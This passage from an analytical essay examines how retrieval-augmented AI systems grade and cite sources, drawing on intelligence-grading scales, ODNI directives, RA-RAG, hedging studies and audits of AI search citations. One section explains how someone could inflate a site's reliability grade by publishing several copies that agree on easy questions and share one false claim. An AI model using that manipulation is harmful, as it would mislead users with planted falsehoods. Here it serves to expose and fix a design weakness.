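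The captains' estimates also varied widely around these averages. When they saw a single grade by itself, their estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". Individual captains were not very consistent either. In another task, they were given one report about each of two camps, for example an A3 and a C1, and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. According to later researchers, about a third of these choices either conflicted with the probabilities the same captain gave or could not be compared with them because the two probabilities were equal.

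More recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and, in a second experiment, 175 members of the public rated information from its grade alone. Their answers depended on the wording of the question. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the letter, which grades the source, in all three comparisons between a good source and a credible claim. When asked how likely it was to be accurate, they preferred E1 (a credible claim from a poor source) to A5 (the reverse) and showed no clear preference in the other two comparisons. The public responded in much the same way, although only 13% had seen the scales before. Earlier work had suggested that people contradict themselves more when the letter and number disagree, but this did not happen in these experiments, which used a different scoring method. No participant saw an actual report, so the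 results may not apply to daily intelligence work.

Samet recommended replacing both scales with one number, the probability that a report is true, which would also be easier for a computer to process. Most software that now grades sources for RAG uses roughly this kind of number.

### Setting the grades by hand

The simplest software gives each type of source a fixed score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government documents, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. People set these values, though language models also favor some types of source over others. The system multiplies the score by a measure of how closely the document matches the question, then ranks the documents by the result. A blog post with a match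 of 0.8 would score 0.40 and rank below a peer-reviewed paper with a match of 0.5, which would score 0.475.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to contain false or misleading medical claims. Across ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The planted documents' average share of the top five places fell only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4, and on two questions they gained a place. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, and the test was easy because every planted document was accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated text. As the researchers acknowledge, anyone who gave a false document a better label would get past the penalty.

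The score of 0.35 for unknown sources is also a problem. In the Admiralty Code, F means there is no basis for judging the source, but this score turns F into a poor grade, below the 0.40 for user-generated content. That default is sensible for medical advice, but it would count against a first-time blogger who had watched the council vote.

Ranking may also be the wrong stage to use a source's grade. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues built a test called CONFACT from claims on which web pages disagree. In one example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC carried Pogba's denial. The larger part of the test has 611 claims, 486 of them false.

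When the models took a majority vote among the retrieved passages, they got almost 80% right, but answering "false" every time would have scored 79.5%. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims so a model can't score well by ignoring one kind. Majority voting scored only about 46 out of 100. It mostly failed on true claims, where misleading pages outnumbered accurate ones.

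They then supplied ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, at three stages. The table gives accuracy, then macro-F1.

| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 / 66.1 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| Remove low-rated sources before ranking | 71.5 / 66.3 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Show the model a description of each source | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.9 / 73.1 |

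Adding credibility to the ranking made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible outlets do not always have the most relevant evidence, and that a single score loses much of what a written description contains. Describing the source to the model when it writes the answer worked best, but gained only about two points in this comparison.

Better ratings might help more, but people don't rate sources reliably. When annotators assessed misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable, they rated about 70% of them trustworthy. In a small trial with 20 claims, four language technology researchers got about half right, whether or not they saw background information on the sources.

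### Estimating reliability from agreement

Nobody can rate every website by hand, so some systems try to work out reliability from the documents themselves. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a method called RA-RAG that does this by checking sources against one another. It prepares its grades in advance:

1. The system takes a set of factual questions and has a language model answer each one several times, using documents from a different source each time. A source without relevant documents gives "I don't know".
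2. The sources vote on each question. At first every vote has the same weight.
3. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out the times it gave "I don't know".
4. The system turns this share into a new voting weight and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

A source that agrees with the winning answer a share *w* of the time gets a weight of *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. With five sources, one that always agrees has a weight of 4, one that agrees 60% of the time has a weight of 2, and one that agrees 20% of the time has a weight of 0. To answer a question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them.

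Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources that each covered about 60% of the questions. In the hardest version, good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table gives the share of correct answers from a small Llama 3 model with nine sources.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
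| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. It also did well on real sources. For two politicians whose statements PolitiFact had fact-checked, it estimated reliabilities of 0.175 and 0.539, against true values of 0.165 and 0.606. For a breaking-news account on X, it estimated 0.660, against a true value of 0.738. It was less accurate at judging this account's individual posts, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to a shortage of other sources on very recent events. They expect the same difficulty with specialised topics.

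RA-RAG can grade a source on questions that other sources also cover, then apply that grade to a claim that only this source makes. But the method as described sets no minimum weight for an answer. If only one source has something relevant, its answer is the only candidate in the vote and wins however poor the source's grade. A developer who wanted the model to withhold claims from a single, poorly graded source would have to add a threshold.

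The more serious weakness is that the artificial bad sources were wrong independently of one another. For each question, Hwang and colleagues created nine different wrong answers, and each bad source that covered the question picked one at random. Seven bad sources would therefore split their votes, while the good ones agreed on the correct answer. Sites that copy one another would instead all vote for the same wrong answer.

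This could go badly. Suppose five websites each answer ten questions. Two are independent and always right, while the other three copy the same source, which gets four questions wrong.

On the six easy questions, all five sources agree. On the other four, the three copies outvote the two independent sites. The system therefore scores the copies as 100% accurate and the independent sites as 60% accurate, the reverse of the truth. The weights become 4 for each copy and 2 for each independent site, so in the next round the copies win the four disputed questions by 12 to 4. Further rounds won't change the estimates.

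The grades then affect later answers. When a user asks a new question on which the two groups disagree, RA-RAG stops after the four highest-rated sources, so it consults all three copies and only one of the independent sites. The wrong answer wins by 12 to 2. If the copies are the only sources for some other claim, that claim reaches the user backed by three apparently excellent sources.

This example is an inference from the method's design, since the experiments did not include copies. It also holds only if the copies outnumber the independent sites on the disputed questions. But copying a site takes little effort, and anyone who wanted to raise a site's grade could publish several versions of it that were accurate on easy questions and shared one false claim.

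Fixed scores avoid this problem, because a blog's score stays at 0.50 however many other blogs repeat it. But somebody has to choose the scores, and a source with a false label gets the wrong one. The alternative is to give each group of copies a single vote before estimating reliability. In the example, the two independent sites would then win the disputed questions by two votes to one, and the system would correctly rate them at 100% and the copied version at 60%. To do this, the system would have to identify which three of the five sites were copies.

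## The case for naming the source and saying that it stands alone

Withholding a claim and grading its source both leave the decision with the model, and the user rarely learns the basis for the resulting answer or refusal. The alternative is to present the evidence with the claim by naming the source, describing its weaknesses and stating that nothing else supports the claim.

The best argument for naming a lone source is that only the user knows what depends on the claim. A model can't set the right threshold for a decision the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether to trust the supposed 49ers player with money. But if the FBI's account is right, it could have told the women who looked him up that the story rested on social media posts. A label also does less harm than a refusal when the claim is true. Someone with a broken dishwasher still learns what error code E47 means and that the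 explanation comes from the manual.

### How US intelligence agencies describe sources

The most detailed rules for this kind of label come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, is meant to help readers judge for themselves how good an analyst's sources are. Analysts have three main tools:

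- A **source reference citation** is a numbered endnote. Analysts add one whenever they name a source in the text or a judgement depends on one. It gives the originator, the date and enough detail to find the document, and it should point to the most original usable source.
- A **source descriptor** is a short account of what makes one source better or worse. It can cover the source's access to the information, motivation, possible bias and expertise, as well as the age of the information and the possibility of deception.
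- A **source summary statement** covers all the sources together. It sets out their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgements, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting".

If the text names a source, as in "according to the ministry", the descriptor should appear there too, so that readers who skip the endnotes still see it. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not just to show how much research they did. A chatbot that ended an answer with a dozen loosely related links would break that rule.

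Summary statements are "strongly encouraged" but not compulsory. A statement on Iraq's biological weapons in 2002 should have disclosed how many of the reports came from Curveball. It might still have misled people, since analysts who believed that other informants corroborated him would have said so. But readers could at least have seen how heavily the evidence depended on him.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives words of likelihood fixed meanings. "Likely" and "probable", for instance, both mean 55% to 80%. Analysts must also explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in what they know. They may not put a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because confidence describes the basis for a judgement and likelihood describes an event. The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements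 just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which seems to conflict with withholding every claim that has only one source.

A newer standard, 206-01, applies these rules to public and commercial information, and so to the kind of material that a chatbot finds. ODNI signed it on December 2, 2024, to replace a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. It calls on agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Pangea Research, in a guide for people who do open-source research, describes the main requirements:

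- If a provider is not the original source, the citation should give the owner or creator of the original data, where it is hosted, and any changes to it.
- Analysts should cite the most stable location available. If a source changes quickly and influenced the conclusions, they must keep a record of it for at least a year.
- Analysts must cite any AI tool they used in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution.
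- A full assessment needs descriptions of source quality, while a daily media summary only has to identify where each item came from.

Several of these would have helped with the cases above. Germain edited his hot-dog page after publishing it, so a link alone would not show which version a chatbot had read. The alleged 49ers impostor's screenshot of an AI Overview did not show how Google's system had reached its answer.

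An ODNI adviser says in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the standard is unclassified and that at least one private firm has said it will model its own sourcing rules on it. However, these documents only set out rules and give no evidence that the rules work. They are also written for professionals with time to weigh a paragraph about sources, and most people using a chatbot don't have that time.

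### A label for an AI answer

Suppose someone asks whether the Tarnbeck jug, an invented water filter, removes lead from tap water. A full label in the style of the directives might read:

> The manufacturer says the Tarnbeck jug removes 99% of lead from tap water. Its product page, dated March 2023, is the only source found for that figure. The company sells the jug, and the page mentions a laboratory test without naming the laboratory or giving the results. Two online shops repeat the claim in the same words, so they add no support. Three searches, including one for independent lead tests of this model, returned 31 pages but no measurements by anyone else. A certificate from an independent testing body would be much stronger evidence.

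Nearly every part of this has a counterpart in the ODNI rules.

| Part of the label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cites the product page, not the shops | Cite the most original source (206) |
| The company sells the jug | Describe motivation and possible bias (206) |
| No laboratory named, no results | Describe validation and completeness (206) |
| March 2023 | Describe the age of the information (206) |
| The shops repeat the page | Give the origin of second-hand data (206-01) and identify real corroboration (206) |
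| Three searches, no other measurements | Explain gaps in knowledge (203) |
| A certificate would be stronger evidence | Identify what would change the level of uncertainty (203) |

Few people want to read six sentences about a jug, so a chatbot could show one line, "The manufacturer claims 99%, but no independent test turned up", and put the rest behind a link. That line keeps the two most important facts, the seller's interest and the lack of an independent test. Because both are in the same sentence as the figure, they are also more likely to be kept when somebody copies the answer into a message. The warning that Curveball was a single source disappeared as his claims moved from one document to the next.

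### What "probably" leaves out

If a model instead wrote that the jug "probably removes 99% of lead", the reader could not tell whether the model had found a good test with slightly inconsistent results or only an advertisement. A parent mixing baby formula would want to treat those two cases very differently.

Knowing the reason also helps people interpret what they find next. Suppose a reader comes across a blog post that repeats the 99% figure. A reader who had seen only "probably" might take the post as confirmation, while one who knew that the figure came from the seller could check whether the blogger had measured anything.

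A statement that names the source is also easier to check than a hedge such as "probably". Anyone can open the page and see who published it. To test the hedge, researchers have to collect many claims with the same wording and count how many were true, because one wrong answer does not show that "probably" was the wrong word.

Hedges are still useful. When the seller is the only source, readers have a serious reason to doubt a claim about lead removal but no reason to doubt the jug's price. Readers who know nothing about water filters may not realise how far to discount a manufacturer's figure, and a judgement from the model could help them. Directive 203 calls for both the likelihood and the reasons for doubt, so the problem is a hedge that gives only the likelihood.

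### How accurately models word their doubts

Getting a model to hedge accurately takes a surprisingly complex system. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built one that gives separate answers from the documents and from the model's own knowledge, such as "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

The model writes short factual notes from its training. It does this six times, with some randomness in five of the runs, because its guesses tend to vary more between runs than the facts it has learned. A small separate network then estimates the chance that each note is true, and software accordingly attaches "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The model writes its answer from the documents and these notes.

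Pham and Tran tested the system on 675 questions, each with four versions of the supporting facts: correct, incomplete, wrong, and a mixture of right and wrong. The table shows how often the "as far as I know" part was right, grouped by the hedge in the final answer.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Qwen3.5-35B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Llama-3.1-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
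| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, claims with more confident hedges were right more often, so the hedges were informative. But Qwen's "I believe" and "likely" claims were wrong more often than right, and neither model's reached 55% accuracy, the minimum that Directive 203 sets for "likely". The system's design may explain this, because it doubles the odds of any note that would help answer the question. A fully useful note with a one-in-three chance of being true is therefore still labeled "I believe". That may be a sensible way to pass notes to a model, but a person reading the phrase would not know about the adjustment.

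The last row is more worrying. Qwen used no hedge in 67% of its answers and Llama in 29%, even though every note came with a phrase and the instructions told the model to use it. These unhedged claims were right only about 60% of the time, well below the rate for claims marked "I am confident". Readers would naturally assume that a claim without a warning didn't need one. A lone-source label that appeared only some of the time could mislead them in the same way.

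The system did better at disclosing disagreement. When the documents were wrong, an ordinary version of Qwen gave a wrong answer without any warning 69.2% of the time. With two voices, this fell to 11.1%, partly because more answers were right and partly because about half of the remaining errors came with a notice that the sources conflicted. For Llama, the rate fell from 26.4% to 14.1%. The comparison slightly favors the new system, because the ordinary version was limited to a short answer that couldn't include a warning. The new system also raised false alarms, flagging conflicts for 12.7% of Qwen's questions and 14.2% of Llama's when the documents were right.

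This method requires a model with some prior knowledge of the subject. On 1,000 questions about state housing law, which Qwen got wrong 60% of the time without documents, the two-voice system scored 2.0 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), while the ordinary version scored 11.4. Many claims found in only one source are about subjects at least as obscure. No model has prior knowledge of a new water jug, so "as far as I know" would add nothing. The model's answer could still include the fact that the page belongs to the seller.

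Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tried to fix the hedges after the model had written its answer. The "retrieval" in the title refers to looking up phrases, not documents. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the model's confidence. The most effective way was to generate 20 answers to the same question and see how many agreed in meaning.
2. Correct the estimate, using questions with known answers to learn how over- or underconfident the model tends to be.
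3. Look up five hedging phrases that express roughly the corrected level of confidence.
4. Have another model rewrite the answer with the help of those phrases.

The goal is calibration, meaning that claims worded as 70% certain should be right about 70% of the time. Across five open models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. It worked better than telling the model to hedge. It also worked better than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without suggested phrases, so models seem to need help turning a number into words.

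However, Yeh and colleagues used three language models in place of human readers to measure how confident each answer sounded. They checked the models' ratings against human ratings, but people may react differently in practice. Generating 20 answers to every question would also be expensive.

Both experiments measured hedges about whether an answer was true, but did not test whether a model can correctly state who published a document, what the publisher stands to gain and whether anyone else supports the claim. Some of this should be easier than estimating a probability, because the publisher's name and the date are often on the page. Counting the sources that support a claim is harder, because the model would have to check every retrieved page and recognise which ones are copies. If it counted only its own links, it would wrongly say that some claims had only one source, since chatbots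 often leave supporting pages uncited.

### When the source matters more than the doubt

Sometimes a hedge would be the wrong kind of warning. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) studied 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres. They had a model answer 1,115 patients' questions using one handbook at a time, and questions about a particular organ went only to the handbooks for that organ. In their example, a heart recipient asks when international travel is safe again. The answer might be three, six or twelve months depending on the handbook, but it would be equally fluent each time and give no sign that the advice is one hospital's policy.

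The same model then compared the answers in pairs. A follow-up two months later, by Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, reported 1,772,261 comparisons, far fewer than the 5.7 million in the first paper, after a recount that avoided counting resumed runs twice. In 91.1% of pairs, at least one handbook had no answer. The rest broke down like this:

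| Relationship between the two answers | Share of pairs where both handbooks answered |
|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 57.3% |
| Same recommendation | 22.9% |
| Substantively different recommendations | 19.8% |
| Direct contradiction | 0.06% |

The 19.8% is a rough figure. When the researchers changed the procedure for comparing answers, the model kept only 4 of 40 "substantively different" labels and changed 31 to "compatible". Some of the differences may also come from errors in finding or summarising the passages. But others are easy to see, such as how often to do blood tests. One kidney handbook recommends them weekly for the first month and monthly after that, while a lung handbook recommends them every Monday and Thursday for 12 weeks.

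Both schedules may be right for the patients they were written for. "You will probably need weekly tests" would be a poor summary of either, and adjusting the stated confidence would not fix it. Li and colleagues advise keeping the organ, the stage of care and the institution attached to the guidance. For example, an answer could begin, "This hospital's handbook for lung recipients recommends...". The label limits the claim to the people it applies to, even though there is no reason to doubt the source's quality or honesty.

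### Labels that nobody reads

One objection is that readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every sentence. If an answer about a small town has ten claims and eight of them come from the council's website, eight identical labels would make it tedious to read. Readers could also miss the label that mattered, perhaps one on a claim about water safety from an anonymous post. False alarms like those in Pham and Tran's experiment would give people another reason to ignore the labels.

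ODNI seems to have anticipated part of this problem, because it tells analysts to avoid "exhaustive source listings" and to describe the qualities of a source that bear on a particular judgement. A chatbot could use one summary statement for the whole answer, such as "Everything below about opening hours and fees comes from the council's website." It could then save individual labels for claims where the source has a motive to mislead, lacks access to the facts, or is out of date, so the council's own fees would need no further warning.

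This makes the answer readable, but it brings back some of the difficulties with grading, because the model has to decide which sources are doubtful and which claims are important, and it may get either wrong. A mistake does less harm than it would under a system that withholds claims, because the reader still gets the information and the general statement about where it came from. But if the model labels other claims and fails to label the anonymous post, the post could look more reliable than it is.

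### "Only source found" is partly about the search

The other objection is that a claim can look like a lone-source claim because the search was poor. The transplant handbooks provide a rare test, since researchers ran two systems over the same questions. With the newer system, the share of answers reporting that a handbook did not cover the question fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points. The share of questions with at least one substantive disagreement rose by 15.9 points, according to Li and colleagues. A patient using the older system could have received one hospital's advice as the only guidance available, even though another handbook in the collection recommended something different.

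The newer system also used a larger model to write and compare the answers, so better searching may not explain the whole change. Either way, whether a source was the only one found depended on the software as well as on the handbooks.

Defenders of labels can accept this and make the wording more specific. "Three searches in English on 4 March found one source" describes the search, so it can be true even if a second source exists. Before using such a label, the model should also search specifically for independent evidence. A query that repeats the manufacturer's slogan will mostly find shops that copied it, while a search for lead tests of filter jugs might find a laboratory that compared several brands.

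Even then, the same label can mean different things depending on the age of the source. If a jug has been on sale for five years and nobody appears to have tested it, the buyer has some reason to be wary of the 99% figure. If a regulator recalled a medicine 20 minutes ago, its notice would be the only source however thorough the search, so the lack of other sources gives a patient no reason to doubt it. The label therefore needs the date of the source as well as the date of the search.

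## The case for reporting what the document says and citing it

To label a source properly, a model has to recognise copies, notice a seller's motives and decide which warnings matter. Many of the tests researchers use for RAG systems are less demanding. They reward a model for reporting its documents accurately and linking each statement to its source page, and leave the reader to decide whether to believe that page. They therefore treat a claim from one page the same as a claim from ten.

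This division of labour makes sense partly because it is much easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Anyone can open a page and see whether it contains the claim, but ProPublica's reporters needed phone numbers and corporate filings to find out that a Texas oil company's website was fiction. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, argue that truth is hard to settle for all but the simplest claims, whereas citations let users draw their own conclusions. They took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose policy requires sources that fully support each statement.

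A faithful model also doesn't overrule documents that somebody chose for a reason. Suppose an employee asks how much notice to give before resigning. The staff handbook requires six weeks, but the model learned in training that four is normal. The handbook is the better guide for this employee. Developers often instruct models to prioritise the supplied documents. For example, a prompt in *CITECHOICE* (2026), modelled on commercial AI search, instructs the model to answer "using only the provided source snapshots".

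Finally, faithful reporting makes it clear who should fix a mistake. The personnel department has to correct the handbook if it is out of date, but the developer is at fault if the handbook is right and the model misreports it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model mixes documents with its own judgement.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives this view its standard definition. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage *P* and an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*."

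In one example, a system states that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited passage says he was born on 25 February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968. It never mentions his age, but the statement passes because a listener can work it out from the dates. If the system had replied only "he was 25 years old", the person checking it would first have to use the earlier conversation to work out who "he" was and what time the reply referred to.

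Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are true. They leave source quality to other measures and assume that the source is a reference, which a real system might select for its trustworthiness. This limit is sensible for a test of how well a model reports its documents, but people go wrong when they treat a high score as evidence that the answer is true.

The person applying the test also adds an attribution that most answers leave out. "According to his website, Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism" is a true sentence. Without its first four words it is false, but it still passes because the checker supplies "according to". A model that applied this view consistently would include the attribution in its answers.

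### Full marks for a false page

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the idea into scores that a computer can calculate. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits an answer into sentences and uses a separate language model to judge whether the cited passages support each one. It produces two scores for citations:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, read together, fully support them.
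- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that count as relevant. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores 0 if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

Suppose the Marlow Street bakery opened in 1994, but its website makes three false claims about its history. A model repeats all three and cites the website each time.

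| Sentence | True? | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery opened in 1987. | No | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It won a national bread prize in 1990. | No | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is the oldest bakery in town. | No | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| **Score** | **0 of 3** | **Recall 100%** | **Precision 100%** |

Suppose another model writes three true sentences. It gives the opening year as 1994, citing the council's licence register and a restaurant review that contains no dates. It gives the address, citing the register again, and adds without a citation that the bakery closes on Mondays. Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 67%. The review doesn't support the opening year, so only two of the three citations count. Precision is therefore also 67%, and the accurate answer scores a third lower than the false one.

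Gao and colleagues knew that citation scores were easy to inflate. A system that copied the top search result and cited it would get an almost perfect citation score. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and checks answers against an answer key, which would catch the false opening date. But there is no answer key when a chatbot answers a new question, so anyone monitoring it has only the citation scores.

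One of their experiments shows the opposite mismatch, in which the more accurate answers had worse support. ChatGPT answered everyday "why" and "how" questions either from five retrieved passages or from memory, with software attaching the closest passage afterwards. Answers from memory contained 18.6% of the expected claims, compared with 12.0% for answers from the passages, but their citation recall was only 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. Search and models have improved a great deal since 2023, but truth and support are still separate measurements.

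### Do the citations support the answers?

This approach depends on citations that support the claims they accompany, and early AI search tools often failed to provide them. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four tools: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence.

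The tools with the most accurate citations also got the lowest ratings for usefulness. This comparison rests on just four averages, but Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that some tools copied their sources closely even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

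*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of whether AI tools could name the source of a quotation. Researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

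Many of the links couldn't be used to check anything, including 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations, which led to error pages. Others led to republished copies. For three of ten excerpts, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of Texas Tribune stories, although its maker had a partnership with the paper. A reader who follows such a link may not notice that the story was first published elsewhere, and could later mistake the original for a second source. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use chatbots to trace quotations, so these figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary questions.

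Three audits from 2026 come closer to ordinary use. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days and received 7,583 AI Overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and had a model check each claim against the text of all the cited pages. The model found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Some of the missing support may have been on social media pages that the researchers did not collect. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

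Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, asked ten models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 30.6% did not faithfully reflect the cited page. Most citations supported the sentence either fully or not at all.

The software company Oumi studied Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews answered a factual question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported claims, so it has an interest in the result. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some reference answers were wrong.

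The failure rates differ largely because the audits measured different things.

| Audit | What it compared | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | Each sentence with its own citations | 48.5% |
| Seo and colleagues (2026) | Each citation with its sentence | 30.6% |
| Webb (2026) | Each claim with the passages Google linked to | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Each claim with the full text of all the cited pages | 11.0% |

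If an answer attaches two links to a sentence and only one supports it, Seo and colleagues count a failed citation, while Xu and colleagues don't count a failed claim. The questions also differed, and over half of those sent to Google were about sports. AI Overviews do fairly well under the most lenient method, but a reader who checks only the linked passage will find much more often that it doesn't support the claim.

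Oumi's figures also show that support and truth are different. Oumi tested 158 questions before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The switch raised the share of correct overviews from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. In the overviews that got the answer wrong, the cited sources supported about half of the claims. Some of those claims will have been true details surrounding a false answer, but a reader who checked one would have found nothing wrong.

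### Are the cited pages any good?

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each page was a suitable type of source for the subject. A personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable. For 19.8% of citations, the type of source was the only fault, so a test that checked only for support would pass them all.

Models that did well at citing suitable sources often did badly at reflecting what those sources said, and vice versa. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but failed to reflect its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku's rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. None of the ten models had low failure rates on both measures.

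All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, so their answers didn't show how much their citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the fidelity check.

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded source pages rather than the answers. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 queries and had a model score each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the site's reputation and a readable layout. The overall score gives extra weight to content.

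| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site's reputation | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5's lead is consistent with its low rate of unsuitable sources in Seo and colleagues' audit, although GPT-5 is now an old model. Smaller gaps in the table are weaker evidence, because the grading model typically differed from human graders by about half a point on a single measure, and the human grades covered only 45 pages. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, the search tool that came third.

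SourceBench covers much of what support tests miss, but it would offer little protection against a single false page. Germain's article had a named author with a real career, a clear owner, a recent date and a direct answer to the question, so it would probably have scored well on at least four of the eight measures. The accuracy score gives some credit to pages that cite evidence or match the consensus, but no measure counts how many independent sources support a claim.

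Other ways of rating sources have the same limit. Using ratings of news sites, Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of Google results as a whole, but slightly less credible ones than its top three links. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook was the second most common source in Oumi's data. It appeared in 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones. This small difference suggests that the type of site is only a weak guide to whether a particular claim is correct.

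Some of the cited pages may have no human author. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. They acknowledge that such text isn't always poor, and a page written by AI can support a sentence as well as any other. But it may be a reworded copy of another page.

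### What a reader can learn from the link

The view assumes that a reader who has the citation can assess the claim. This is mostly right when the cited source doesn't support the statement. One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data included the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Anyone who read the page carefully could spot the mistake. But the reader has to open the link, which many people don't do, and the link has to work. In Seo and colleagues' audit, the share of citations that led to sources no longer accessible ranged from 2.1% to 15.5% across models.

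A different problem arises when a citation supports its statement but the only source is a poor one. Readers who open the bakery's website will find 1987, the date the answer gave. They may become more confident, although they have learned nothing new about when the bakery opened. To discover the problem, they would have to look for other sources, which they hoped the chatbot had done.

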